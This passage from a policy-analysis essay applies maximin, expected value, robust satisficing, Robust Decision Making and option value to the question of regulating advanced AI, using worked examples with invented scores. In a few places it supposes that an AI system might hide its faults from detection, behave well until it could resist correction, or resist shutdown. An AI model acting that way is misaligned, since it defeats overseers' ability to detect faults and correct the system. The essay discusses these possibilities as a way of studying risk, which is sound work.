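Maximin ignores probabilities, so a government using it would choose the long halt whether the chance of the uncorrectable case was 60 per cent or one in a million. At one in a million, the expected score is almost 100 for light rules and 50 for the halt. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, makes this objection using the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious long-term fault that the trials missed. A regulator following maximin would have to reject the drug.

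A defender of maximin can answer that the drug regulator should use the probability it has, since maximin is for people who have none. Sunstein gives a similar reply to economists who say that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. He thinks they have assumed away the uncertainty the rule was meant to deal with. But he concedes that their objection could work when people can put limits on the probability. People who know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, for example, know enough not to spend without limit to prevent it. Sunstein also thinks that total ignorance is rare in regulation. People who can't say whether AI has a 5 or a 60 per cent chance of being uncorrectable are still in a different position from people who can't rule out one in a million.

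Regulation can have catastrophic worst cases too. Phillips-Robins notes that research on dangerous pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or start it, and that AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) calls a strong version of the principle "literally paralyzing" because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

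Maximin avoids this paralysis because it compares the dangers on both sides instead of forbidding everything dangerous. Suppose enforcing a halt could lead to a major war, which lowers the halt's score in the correctable case from 50 to 20. The halt's worst score is then lower than staged development's 40, so maximin picks staged development. The rule has no built-in preference for restriction, but a government biases it that way if it imagines the worst that AI could do and then assumes that a halt would go smoothly.

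Maximin has a further problem when every policy leaves some chance of the same catastrophe. Suppose the halt's score of 70 in the uncorrectable case stands for a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster worth 0, perhaps because a country breaks the agreement. Suppose also that staged development's 40 stands for a 40 per cent chance of the good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of the disaster. If analysts list these outcomes separately, the worst score is 0 for all three policies, so maximin does not distinguish between them, while expected value gives the same answer as before.

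Gardiner's condition that outcomes be realistic might exclude some of these disasters. But deciding that an outcome is too unlikely to count requires some idea of its probability, as both Phillips-Robins and Sunstein notice. A defender could keep the original scores and apply maximin only across the two main cases, whose probabilities are disputed. That works, but it means relying on rough probabilities within each case while refusing to assign any to the cases themselves.

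### Whether a rough probability is better than none

Phillips-Robins goes further and argues that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea for anyone who has to make policy. His paper, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes guidance for American federal agencies on catastrophic risks. He draws on the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people behave as if they had assigned probabilities even when they say they can't. For example, someone who takes the subway to work must think a terrorist attack there is very unlikely. A policymaker likewise has to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and is in effect betting on the result.

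Given the figures in the table, someone who prefers the long halt to staged development is acting as if there were at least a 57 per cent chance that advanced AI can't be corrected. Phillips-Robins would want them to state that probability openly, so that others could question and improve it. He accepts that people are bad at estimating probabilities, but points out that the same biases affect the intuitions behind precautionary rules.

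Sunstein doesn't think choices reveal enough to settle the matter. He says one could also work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about strangers and passing cars, but that wouldn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who said a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but doubted that anyone would act on it. Similarly, someone who chooses the halt by maximin may not think the uncorrectable case is likely, so the 57 per cent would describe their choice rather than a belief.

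The philosopher John Broome recommends making the best estimates one can and maximising expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that a policy chosen this way may do terribly on other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. Suppose the government's best guess is that $p$ is 15 per cent. Light rules then score 85 and staged development 82.5. At 40 per cent, light rules score 60 and staged development 70. By choosing light rules, the government gains 2.5 points if 15 per cent is the better estimate and loses 10 if 40 per cent is.

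A government can use rough probabilities without depending on a single guess. Breakeven analysis shows how far an estimate would have to move to change the decision. Sunstein recommends it when uncertainty is bounded, and gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worthwhile anywhere in that range, so the government can decide without knowing the exact figure. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss breakeven analysis for AI rules that do not suit ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

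Staged development has the highest expected score between the breakeven points of 20 and 57 per cent. Advisers whose estimates run from 25 to 50 per cent can therefore agree on it even though they disagree about AI. If their estimates run from 10 to 70 per cent, no policy is best across the whole range, but they can compare how far each could fall short of the best one. Staged development scores 5 points below light rules at 10 per cent and 9 points below the halt at 70 per cent. Light rules fall as much as 34 points short, and the halt as much as 38. Advisers who accept these scores therefore have a good reason to choose staged development even when their estimates are this far apart.

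The scores themselves may be hard to accept. The table gives disaster a score of 0 and the good outcome 100, as if a permanent catastrophe were about as bad as success is good. If disaster scores −1,000 instead and its chances stay the same, then in the uncorrectable case light rules score −1,000, staged development −560 and the halt −230. By expected value, light rules are now best only if the chance that AI is uncorrectable is below about 2 per cent, and the halt is best if it is above about 11 per cent. The halt is now also the best choice under minimax regret. Someone who says the risk is low but extinction would be unimaginably bad may therefore have to support stricter policies than someone who thinks the risk is moderate and values the outcomes as in the original table.

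If a disaster is judged bad enough, almost any probability of it will dominate the calculation. Phillips-Robins calls this the problem of fanaticism. He mentions the legal scholar Richard Posner's example of particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. Placing a large enough value on human survival might have justified banning them all. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to begin with numbers but also to give a convincing argument in words, especially when a decision depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. He is sceptical of treating extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept small risks of death for other things they value.

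### Good enough across many estimates

The version of satisficing that researchers most often recommend under deep uncertainty is what Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call robust satisficing. A decision-maker first decides what counts as good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. This is less strict than requiring a minimum in every case. RAND researchers recommend something similar for policies they test in many simulated futures.

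Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to an election in which each probability estimate that fits the evidence is a voter. Each voter approves every policy whose expected score is good enough, and the policy with the most approvals wins. An older rule, the domain criterion, is more like an ordinary election, in which each voter supports only their favourite.

For example, suppose 100 voters choose from the original table, and their values for $p$ are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If each votes for one favourite, light rules get 20 votes, staged development about 37 and the halt about 43, so the halt wins. Then a slightly stricter halt is added, scoring 43 if AI is correctable and 72 if it is not. It takes about 22 votes from the original halt, leaving it with 21. Staged development now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about it.

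Suppose that under approval voting, each voter approves every policy with an expected score of at least 60. Light rules get 40 approvals, staged development 60 and the halt 50. The stricter halt gets about 41, but adding it takes no approvals from the others, so staged development still wins. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this an important advantage, because people can divide one policy into as many slightly different versions as they like. But the result depends on the minimum score. If it were 55, the halt would win with 75 approvals to staged development's 70.

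Counting voters may also bring back the probabilities that the rule was supposed to avoid. Spreading 100 voters evenly treats every value of $p$ as equally important. If that means each value is equally likely to be right, the values average 50 per cent, and the government could have used expected value with that figure. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. Perhaps no single estimate is right, and the whole range most accurately describes what the evidence supports. In that case, the number of approvals measures how much of the range favours a policy, rather than the probability that the policy is best.

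They admit that this reply is much weaker when people count possible futures instead of probability estimates, since exactly one future will happen. With the two cases considered here and a minimum score of 60, each policy passes in exactly one case, so breaking the tie requires a view about which case matters more. If analysts split the correctable case into two versions, one with quick repairs and one with slow ones, light rules and staged development might each pass in two futures and the halt in only one. The analysts would then have favoured looser policies just by describing one case in more detail.

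Mogensen and Thorstad also disagree with RAND researchers about what "good enough" should mean. The RAND researchers often define it as having a small regret, partly because officials want to avoid choices that will look foolish later. But then whether a policy is good enough depends on which other policies are on the list. If the government accepts any policy whose largest regret is at most 50, staged development and the halt both pass in the original comparison. Adding the permanent ban raises staged development's largest regret to 55, so it fails.

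They prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. They argue that the Earth becoming uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. That seems right as a description of catastrophe, but a fixed standard can leave a government with no acceptable policy. Officials would still have to choose, and they could at least use regret to identify which policy came closest to the best they could have done.

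Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have proved that robust satisficing is the right rule. Nobody can yet check whether it leads to better decisions over the very long term, and some other voting method might work better than approval voting.

One way to combine the rules is to exclude policies that fall below a minimum and then choose the remaining policy with the highest expected value. Sunstein mentions experiments in which people chose principles for distributing goods. Most wanted to maximise the average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. The experiments were about fairness, so they offer only indirect support for treating catastrophic risks the same way.

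If the minimum is 40 in both cases, this approach excludes light rules whatever their expected score, and staged development is best for anyone who puts $p$ below 57 per cent. If the minimum is 41, only the halt remains. Since one point can make so much difference, the government should explain what would happen to people at the minimum it chooses and why anything worse would be unacceptable.

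## Testing a policy against many possible futures

Staged development's score of 40 in the uncorrectable case was a single invented number covering many different futures. In some of them a regulator stops a faulty system within hours, and in others the order to stop it comes a month too late. With Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the 1990s, analysts use a computer to calculate how a policy would do in each of hundreds or thousands of futures, then look for what the failures have in common.

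The method grew out of an argument at RAND about war simulations. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and while a British task force was sailing there, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the result. Everyone knew roughly which forces would fight, but the modellers declined, saying their models were for insight rather than prediction. Lempert and his colleagues came to think the sceptics had asked the wrong question. A model that can't predict a war may still help a commander decide which ships to bring, if it shows which plans work under many different assumptions. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

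### The steps

Analysts begin by framing the decision with the people who have to make it. They list the uncertain factors outside the group's control, the available policy levers, the relationships between the two, and the measures of success. In an early application, Lempert and a colleague compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. They included thirty uncertain factors, such as how quickly new technology would become cheaper. To model the relationships, they simulated an economy in which producers chose between technologies and learned from one another's experience. They judged the policies by world economic output and greenhouse gas emissions.

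Next, the analysts run every policy in every future. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain factors. The early climate study used 1,611 futures, chosen to be as varied as possible. All reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

The analysts then search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails. One common program starts with all the futures and repeatedly narrows the range of one factor at a time, discarding futures where failures are rare, until the policy fails in most of those that remain. The early climate study predated such programs and used sampling to identify the most influential factors. The tax alone did best only where climate damage was small or new technology spread easily, and even there the combined policy was usually only slightly worse. Elsewhere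 the combined policy did better.

Knowing where a policy fails helps people redesign it. They might add a measure, or an instruction to change course if a particular warning sign appears, and run the new version through the same futures. They can also have a computer search for futures that would overturn their conclusions. The climate study's conclusions were based on six of the thirty factors, so a program searched the other 24 for such futures. It ran for most of the time the paper was being written and found none.

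Finally, the analysts show the decision-makers what each policy gains and gives up, and under which conditions. The decision-makers may then choose a policy, or go back and change the goals or options. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, calls this "deliberation with analysis" and recommends using several models instead of relying on one. People don't have to agree about the future before choosing a policy, as long as they can see under which conditions each one would fail.

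RDM does not settle which decision rule to use. Analysts have combined it with several, including minimax regret.

### A hundred models of the climate

In July 2026, Lisa Rennels of Stanford University and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. Economists study such policies with integrated assessment models, which join a simplified climate to a simplified economy. Rennels and colleagues collected published versions of the main components. They had five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible (2050 or 2100), and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. Combining them in every possible way gave

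$$5\times2\times2\times5=100$$

models. For each model they calculated the emissions plan that would be best if that model were true. They then tested all 100 plans in all 100 models, which gave 10,000 results, and calculated the regret for each.

The plan with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80 per cent of the plans take longer, and 30 per cent take until after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also worked out which plan maximises expected value for someone who considers all 100 models equally likely. It reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret plan. Under the minimax-regret plan, expected peak warming averages 2.2°C and does not exceed 2.6°C in any model. Across all the plans, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst combination of plan and model.

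The quick plan comes out best because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes more than the ideal amount causes four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth instead of reducing output one year at a time. Economists disagree about whether it does, and the minimax-regret plan in effect insures against the possibility.

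The plan with the smallest average regret also reaches zero in 2050 and is almost identical until then, so the result does not depend entirely on the worst case. It still depends on what the researchers included. They left out tipping points in the climate system, had few estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and assumed that nobody changes a plan after learning more. They also compared only plans that were ideal for one of the models, so a compromise plan might have had a smaller maximum regret. A full RDM exercise would have gone on to redesign the plan that performed best.

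Climate researchers, unlike AI researchers, have a large stock of models they can check. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) reviews the best-known of these, DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992 and he and others have revised many times. Its equations calculate how much carbon emissions add to the air, how much that carbon warms the planet, and how much economic output the warming destroys. Other researchers compared the climate part of the 2016 version with much more detailed climate models, found that it was wrongly calibrated, and recalibrated it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can also estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C.

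Nobody can give a similar range for how much a given rise in AI capability shortens the time people have to fix a fault, because there is no historical record of superintelligent systems to test an estimate against. Even in climate research, leaving something out can greatly change an estimate. Cai reports that including five interacting tipping points raised the estimated harm from an extra tonne of carbon nearly eightfold.

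### Staged development in 54 invented futures

A small example shows how the method would work for correctability. It has six uncertain factors.

| Uncertain factor | Values tried |
|---|---|
| Time to detect a serious fault | 1, 10 or 50 days |
| Time to decide on a stop and complete it | 1, 10 or 30 days |
| Growth in capability | The time before harm becomes permanent halves every 6, 12 or 24 months |
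| Transfer of repairs | A repair carries over to the next model, or it doesn't |
| Rivals' compliance | Rivals follow the same rules, or they ignore them |
| Cost of delay | 6 to 14 per cent of one year's GDP for each year of delay |

The values are illustrative, though some are loosely based on fact. OpenAI took 54 days to discover one of its intrusions in 2026, and nine days to shut down the last copy of a model. For the cost of delay, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a world that develops autonomous AI with one that only uses AI to assist people. It estimates that, to be worthwhile, giving up autonomous AI until 2045 would have to bring other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is 6 to 14 per cent of GDP a year.

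Suppose that with today's systems a serious fault takes 360 days to do permanent harm, and that one appears in two years' time. If the repair doesn't carry over, the fault returns in the next model a year later, when there is less time to deal with it. Staged development then fails if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{stop}}>360\times2^{-m/h},$$

where $m$ is the number of months until the fault appears (24, or 36 if it returns) and $h$ is the number of months in which the deadline halves. If the deadline halves every six months, only 22.5 days are left after two years. A developer who takes ten days to detect the fault and ten to stop the system succeeds with two and a half days to spare. If stopping takes 30 days, it comes too late.

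If we set aside rivals and cost for now, the other four factors give $3\times3\times3\times2=54$ futures, and staged development fails in 16 of them. No one has claimed that the 54 futures are equally likely, so this doesn't mean staged development has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

A search for the conditions under which the policy fails would first find fast growth in capability. The deadline halves every six months in 18 of the futures, and the policy fails in 13 of those and succeeds in five. Adding the condition that repairs don't carry over narrows the set to nine futures with eight failures, which is more precise but misses half of all the failures. Analysts have to balance including the failures against excluding the successes, and the description must also be short enough for a minister to use. If they let the program combine factors, it could find a better description, which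 is that staged development fails whenever detecting the fault and stopping the system take longer than the harm takes to become permanent. This covers all 16 failures and no successes.

The government could now try to improve the policy by requiring an automatic shutdown that works within a day, monitoring that finds serious faults within a day, or both. The table gives the results, with invented figures for how much each requirement would slow development.

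| Version of staged development | Failures in 54 futures | Added delay | Cost as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | None | None |
| Stop within a day | 12 | 2 months | 1 to 2.3% |
| Detect within a day | 9 | 4 months | 2 to 4.7% |
| Both | 0 | 6 months | 3 to 7% |

Faster detection prevents more failures than faster stopping, and only the two together prevent them all. This would have been hard to guess from the list of factors.

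So far, we have assumed that rivals follow the same rules. Suppose instead that a rival with equally capable systems ignores them, and takes 50 days to detect a fault and 30 days to stop a system. A permanent disaster then occurs in 27 of the 54 futures, however quickly the home country responds. A government that thought such a rival was likely would gain more from an agreement with it than from further improving its own monitoring.

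### What researchers have tried for AI

The most detailed plan for using these methods in AI governance comes from a series on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the methods, and *Rebooting AI Governance* (2023) explains how to apply them to AI. It proposes a simulation in which governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. A program would look for futures in which existing policies do badly, search for better combinations of measures, and then test the best ones in tens of thousands of other futures.

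The author warns against simply borrowing a model like DICE, which assumes that people foresee the future perfectly and that markets stay in balance. Neither assumption suits a sudden jump in AI capability, when people might panic. The author sketches two uses, one on fairness and one on existential risk, and calls both very rough. Nobody ran the model, and the author knew of no earlier attempt to apply these methods to AI governance.

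The plan could use much of the same model as MTAIR, a project to map and model disagreements about AI risk. MTAIR's longer-term aim was to estimate the probability of particular outcomes, such as a given type of catastrophe, using experts' estimates that users could replace with their own. The plan would instead use RDM to look for policies that don't depend on getting those probabilities right.

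Others have since suggested an open-source model that policy organisations could adapt to prepare for shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off the supply of AI chips. But they warn that organisations that now make different mistakes might all start making the same one if they base their plans on the same model.

Some recent work considers many futures without generating them by computer. In *AI Preparedness*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considers twenty policy options against five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement. Girven describes 52 sessions of RAND's crisis exercises, in which officials, researchers and business people played through one of nine emergencies involving AGI. Players can notice things that a programmer wouldn't think to include, such as an official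 hesitating to give an order. But 52 two-hour sessions can't cover many combinations of six factors.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making (RDM) for deciding which emergency capabilities governments should build. Any broad set of scenarios will call for more capabilities than a government can afford, so the paper suggests favouring those that are useful in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. It warns that governments may otherwise prepare for whichever risk is in the news.

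At least one researcher has completed a robust decision making (RDM) analysis of AI policy. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tests automation policies in thousands of possible futures for their effects on economic growth and inequality. Growth and inequality are easier to model than correctability, because economists have long records of how earlier technologies affected wages and output.

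*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a smaller simulation, closer to the question of control, to test a rule for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system as evidence about its reliability changes. The simulated AI is sometimes reliable and sometimes degraded, noisy or improving. The rule takes authority away when the evidence gets worse and can return it when the evidence improves. This is a sensible way to treat a system that makes unintentional mistakes, but a system that behaved well until it had enough authority to resist correction would be a much harder test.

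Economists have begun to model pauses and the pace of development, as in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a model that applies every step of robust decision making (RDM) to the question of whether advanced AI can be corrected.

### Whether the results only repeat the assumptions

In the invented example, the search showed that staged development fails when the response is slower than the deadline, but that already followed from the formula. Critics can make the same objection to far more elaborate models, whose results may be consequences of the formulas and ranges that somebody chose at the start.

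The choice of ranges can decide the answer. If the slowest detection time in the example is 20 days instead of 50, faster stopping becomes the better investment, because it reduces the failures to six while faster detection reduces them only to nine. A modeller who wanted to sell monitoring software could therefore choose a range that favours faster detection.

Published models of AI policy have the same weakness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) runs its model of AI pauses twice, once assuming that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and once assuming 36. In both runs, a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. But both runs also assume a 12-month target for catching up and a 12-month window for the leader, so their agreement is weak evidence about how long a real leader could pause.

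Defenders of RDM reply that people make assumptions anyway, and that the method forces them to write the assumptions down and see what follows from each. An official who says that regulators will stop a dangerous system in time is also assuming a detection time and a stopping time, usually without stating either. Once the numbers are in a table, a critic can change 50 days to 20 and show that the advice changes, which isn't possible when the assumptions are unstated.

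Trying several assumptions can also reveal conclusions that hold under all of them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models the growth and the existential risk that very powerful AI might bring. A benevolent planner with a degree of risk aversion that the paper calls realistic would avoid developing such AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. That result depends heavily on how risk-averse the planner is assumed to be. But the paper also finds that society spends far too little on AI safety, even when the planner is less risk-averse. A government could act on that finding without first deciding how risk-averse it should be.

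The reply works best for assumptions that appear in the table. The example fixes the time a fault takes to do permanent harm today at 360 days, so a search over the six factors never tests that number. If it were 90 days, staged development would fail in nine of the 54 futures even with both improvements. A more serious assumption is in the formula itself, which treats the time to detect a fault as unrelated to capability. A more capable system might be better at hiding its faults, in which case detection would become slower as the deadline became shorter. Many researchers who expect advanced AI to be uncorrectable believe something like this, so leaving it out of the model amounts to assuming they are wrong on this point.

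A computer can search a model for surprising combinations of factors, but it can't add a relationship that nobody wrote into the model. The best remedy is probably to have people who disagree build separate models. If a modeller who expects AI to hide its faults and one who expects steady warnings both find that a policy works, that is much stronger evidence than 10,000 runs of either model. If the policy works in only one model, the disagreement at least points to something researchers could try to measure.

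*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, written by a philosopher for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, defends RDM on more modest grounds. It treats RDM as a heuristic, a practical procedure that helps institutions decide well when they are deeply uncertain, and not as a definition of what makes a decision right. That seems a fair standard, but it makes the method's record important. Researchers have tested some of RDM's tools in laboratories and in the field, but still have limited evidence about how much it improves real decisions. The models are also expensive to build, which is one reason to start with a small one.

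A government could get some of the most useful numbers without a model by having developers run unannounced drills. These would measure how long staff take to notice a planted fault and how long they then take to shut down every copy of the system. Drills can't show how quickly harm would become permanent, but they would replace two guesses in the table with evidence.

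## The value of waiting when a choice cannot be undone

Evidence from a drill helps a government only if it arrives before the government commits to a policy. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open so that people can make it later with better information. People who want to slow AI down and people who want to delay regulating it both appeal to this idea, so we need to be exact about when it applies.

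### Forests, factories and three conditions

The idea entered economics in 1974 through two papers on the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce the net benefit of an activity, which is a reason to restrict it. People who leave a valley wild can still build in it later, but if they build first, they can't restore the valley after learning what it was worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He found that planners who replace every uncertain value with its average will make the irreversible choice too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

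Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now is worth

$$-1600+200+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{200}{1.1^{t}}=600\text{ dollars}.$$

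That looks like a good investment. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price has risen, which is worth

$$\frac12\left(-\frac{1600}{1.1}+\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\frac{300}{1.1^{t}}\right)\approx 773\text{ dollars}.$$

By waiting, the firm gives up this year's sale but avoids owning a factory whose widgets sell for $100. Waiting is therefore worth $173 more than building now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already given the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of delay exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

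Waiting has this extra value under three conditions. The choice must be hard to undo, since a firm that could sell its factory back for $1,600 would lose nothing by building at once. Information must arrive during the wait, and the decision-maker must still be free to act on it. If the firm had promised its shareholders a factory whatever happened to the price, it could not use the news.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal that not every series of decisions contains a real option. The decision-maker also needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision still to make. A government does not keep an option open by saying it will regulate AI "when the evidence is in" if it has no legal power to do so and no majority to pass a law granting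 that power.

Doing less doesn't always preserve flexibility. According to Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, the 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in a straight line. Later economists found apparent exceptions when people can choose how much to invest. In one, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more machines so that it can take advantage of a high price. Narain and colleagues defend the general rule by defining flexibility more carefully, so that the most flexible choice depends on the situation and need not be the smallest investment. Similarly, a government that hires no inspectors while it waits for evidence about AI may have fewer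 choices when the evidence comes.

### What a test is worth

We can use the invented scores from earlier to calculate the value of information about AI. Releasing powerful AI now scores 100 if AI is correctable and 0 if it isn't. Holding back scores 50 if AI is correctable and 70 if it isn't. The minister still puts the chance that AI is uncorrectable at 40 per cent. We leave out staged development for now, so the choice is all or nothing.

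With no further information, releasing is worth $0.6\times100+0.4\times0=60$ and holding back is worth $0.6\times50+0.4\times70=58$. The minister should release, though only just.

If she could find out for certain which case is real, she would release in the correctable case and hold back in the uncorrectable one. Before knowing the answer, she could expect a score of

$$0.6\times100+0.4\times70=88.$$

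Perfect information is therefore worth 28 points. Nobody can give her that, but she might have the repair test described earlier, which AI passes 90 per cent of the time if it is correctable and 60 per cent of the time if it is not. Out of 100 situations, the results would be as follows.

| Result | Correctable | Uncorrectable | Average score if she releases | Average score if she holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
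| Pass | 54 | 24 | 69 | 56 |
| Fail | 6 | 16 | 27 | 65 |

She should release after a pass and hold back after a failure. Her expected score is then

$$\frac{54\times100+24\times0+6\times50+16\times70}{100}=68.2,$$

so the test is worth 8.2 points, less than a third of what certainty would be worth. By Bernanke's rule, she should wait for the result if waiting costs her less than that. How long a delay this would justify also depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

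All of the test's value comes from failures, because after a pass she releases the AI, as she would have done without the test. The test would be worth only 4.1 points if her colleagues overruled her after half of the failures and released the AI anyway, and nothing if they always overruled her. A test that AI passes equally often in both cases is also worth nothing, because any result leaves her estimate at 40 per cent and she releases.

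A good test can be useless to someone who has nearly made up their mind. Releasing and holding back score the same when the chance of the uncorrectable case is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. An adviser who initially puts that chance at 10 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent after a failure and still recommend release. One who starts at 70 per cent would still recommend holding back after a pass, which would lower the estimate only to 61 per cent. With these scores, the test can change the advice only of people who start between about 15 and 52 per cent. Information is so valuable to the minister because she starts very close to 42 per cent.

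The test is worth less once staged development is again an option. Staged development scores 90 if advanced AI can be corrected and 40 if it can't, which gives the minister an expected score of 70 before any test. The test raises that only to 72.4, because information adds less when one policy already does fairly well in both cases. However, staged development scores 40 in the uncorrectable case partly because a regulator learns something along the way and stops in time, so that score already includes some option value.

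### Learning by waiting or by using

The minister's test takes place while she waits. Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about whether people can learn much while waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, such as schools, hospitals and banks, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology produces more, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might not manage to give up language models even after finding that these harm learning. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology only when

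$$\text{extra output now}>\mu\,\lambda\,\eta\,L.$$

Here $\mu$ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the harm would become apparent, $\eta$ is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and $L$ is what it would lose if it couldn't. If every sector could switch back, $\eta$ would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive. Otherwise some should wait. As time passes without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and more sectors can adopt it.

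Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual even if society is indifferent to risk. They also find that when the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster usually calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows with its capabilities. Private companies tend to adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Where regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is lower may help.

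These results depend on the assumption that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and considers the opposite assumption, that harms come to light only when people use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 40 per cent chance of also doing damage of 3 in each. Using it for one period loses 0.2 on average. But that period reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop. If it isn't, they gain another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 today. Adopting AI at once is therefore worth

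$$(1-0.4\times3)+0.9\times0.6\times1=0.34.$$

So it can be right to adopt AI even when the first period has an expected loss. If people could not stop in the second period, the same decision would be worth $-0.2+0.9\times(-0.2)=-0.38$, and they should not adopt AI everywhere. Gans finds that some limited adoption can still make sense when it can't be reversed, because people learn from it.

Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he notes that fears of catastrophe concern artificial general intelligence more than today's systems. People can still respond after they learn from experience that AI spreads misinformation, but not after they learn that a system was uncorrectable. His argument is a good one for using today's AI widely and watching what happens, but it does not support using a much more capable system widely to find out whether it would resist shutdown.

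Pilots are a middle option between full use and no use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares a company that deploys AI at once, one that waits, and one that pays a limited amount for a trial and decides afterwards. Waiting and running a trial both keep the company flexible, but only the trial teaches it how AI would work in its own offices. Staged development applies the same approach to a whole industry. It works as long as the possible loss from each stage is limited, and researchers disagree about whether that is true for very capable systems.

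Outsiders also learn little by waiting if companies decide what to disclose. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that knows the true state of its technology and controls how often it publishes signs of performance and safety. When controlling publication is cheap enough, the company does best by ceasing to publish at certain moments, including just before a major change of direction. This result is theoretical and doesn't describe any actual company, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure could stop just when a government most needs it.

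### Which act cannot be undone

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) uses real options theory to argue for holding off on AI bills. A regulator can act now or keep its authority in reserve until it knows more, and passing a law uses up some of that flexibility. People who worry about powerful AI usually apply the theory the other way, treating release as the irreversible act and regulation as a way to buy time. Rinehart thinks the usual complaint that government is too slow for technology is backwards, because in a new market it is often best to see where problems arise before legislating.

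Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave the public unprotected. American agencies already have more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He admits that keeping regulators' options open creates uncertainty for companies, which often prefer a clear rule, but he thinks hurried state laws could be worse. He also thinks that the federal government should handle speculative risks, and that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention.

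How far each side is right depends on the particular act, since some releases are easy to reverse and some regulations are not.

| Act | How people could undo it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model through the developer's own servers | Withdraw it | Harm already done, and customers who depend on it |
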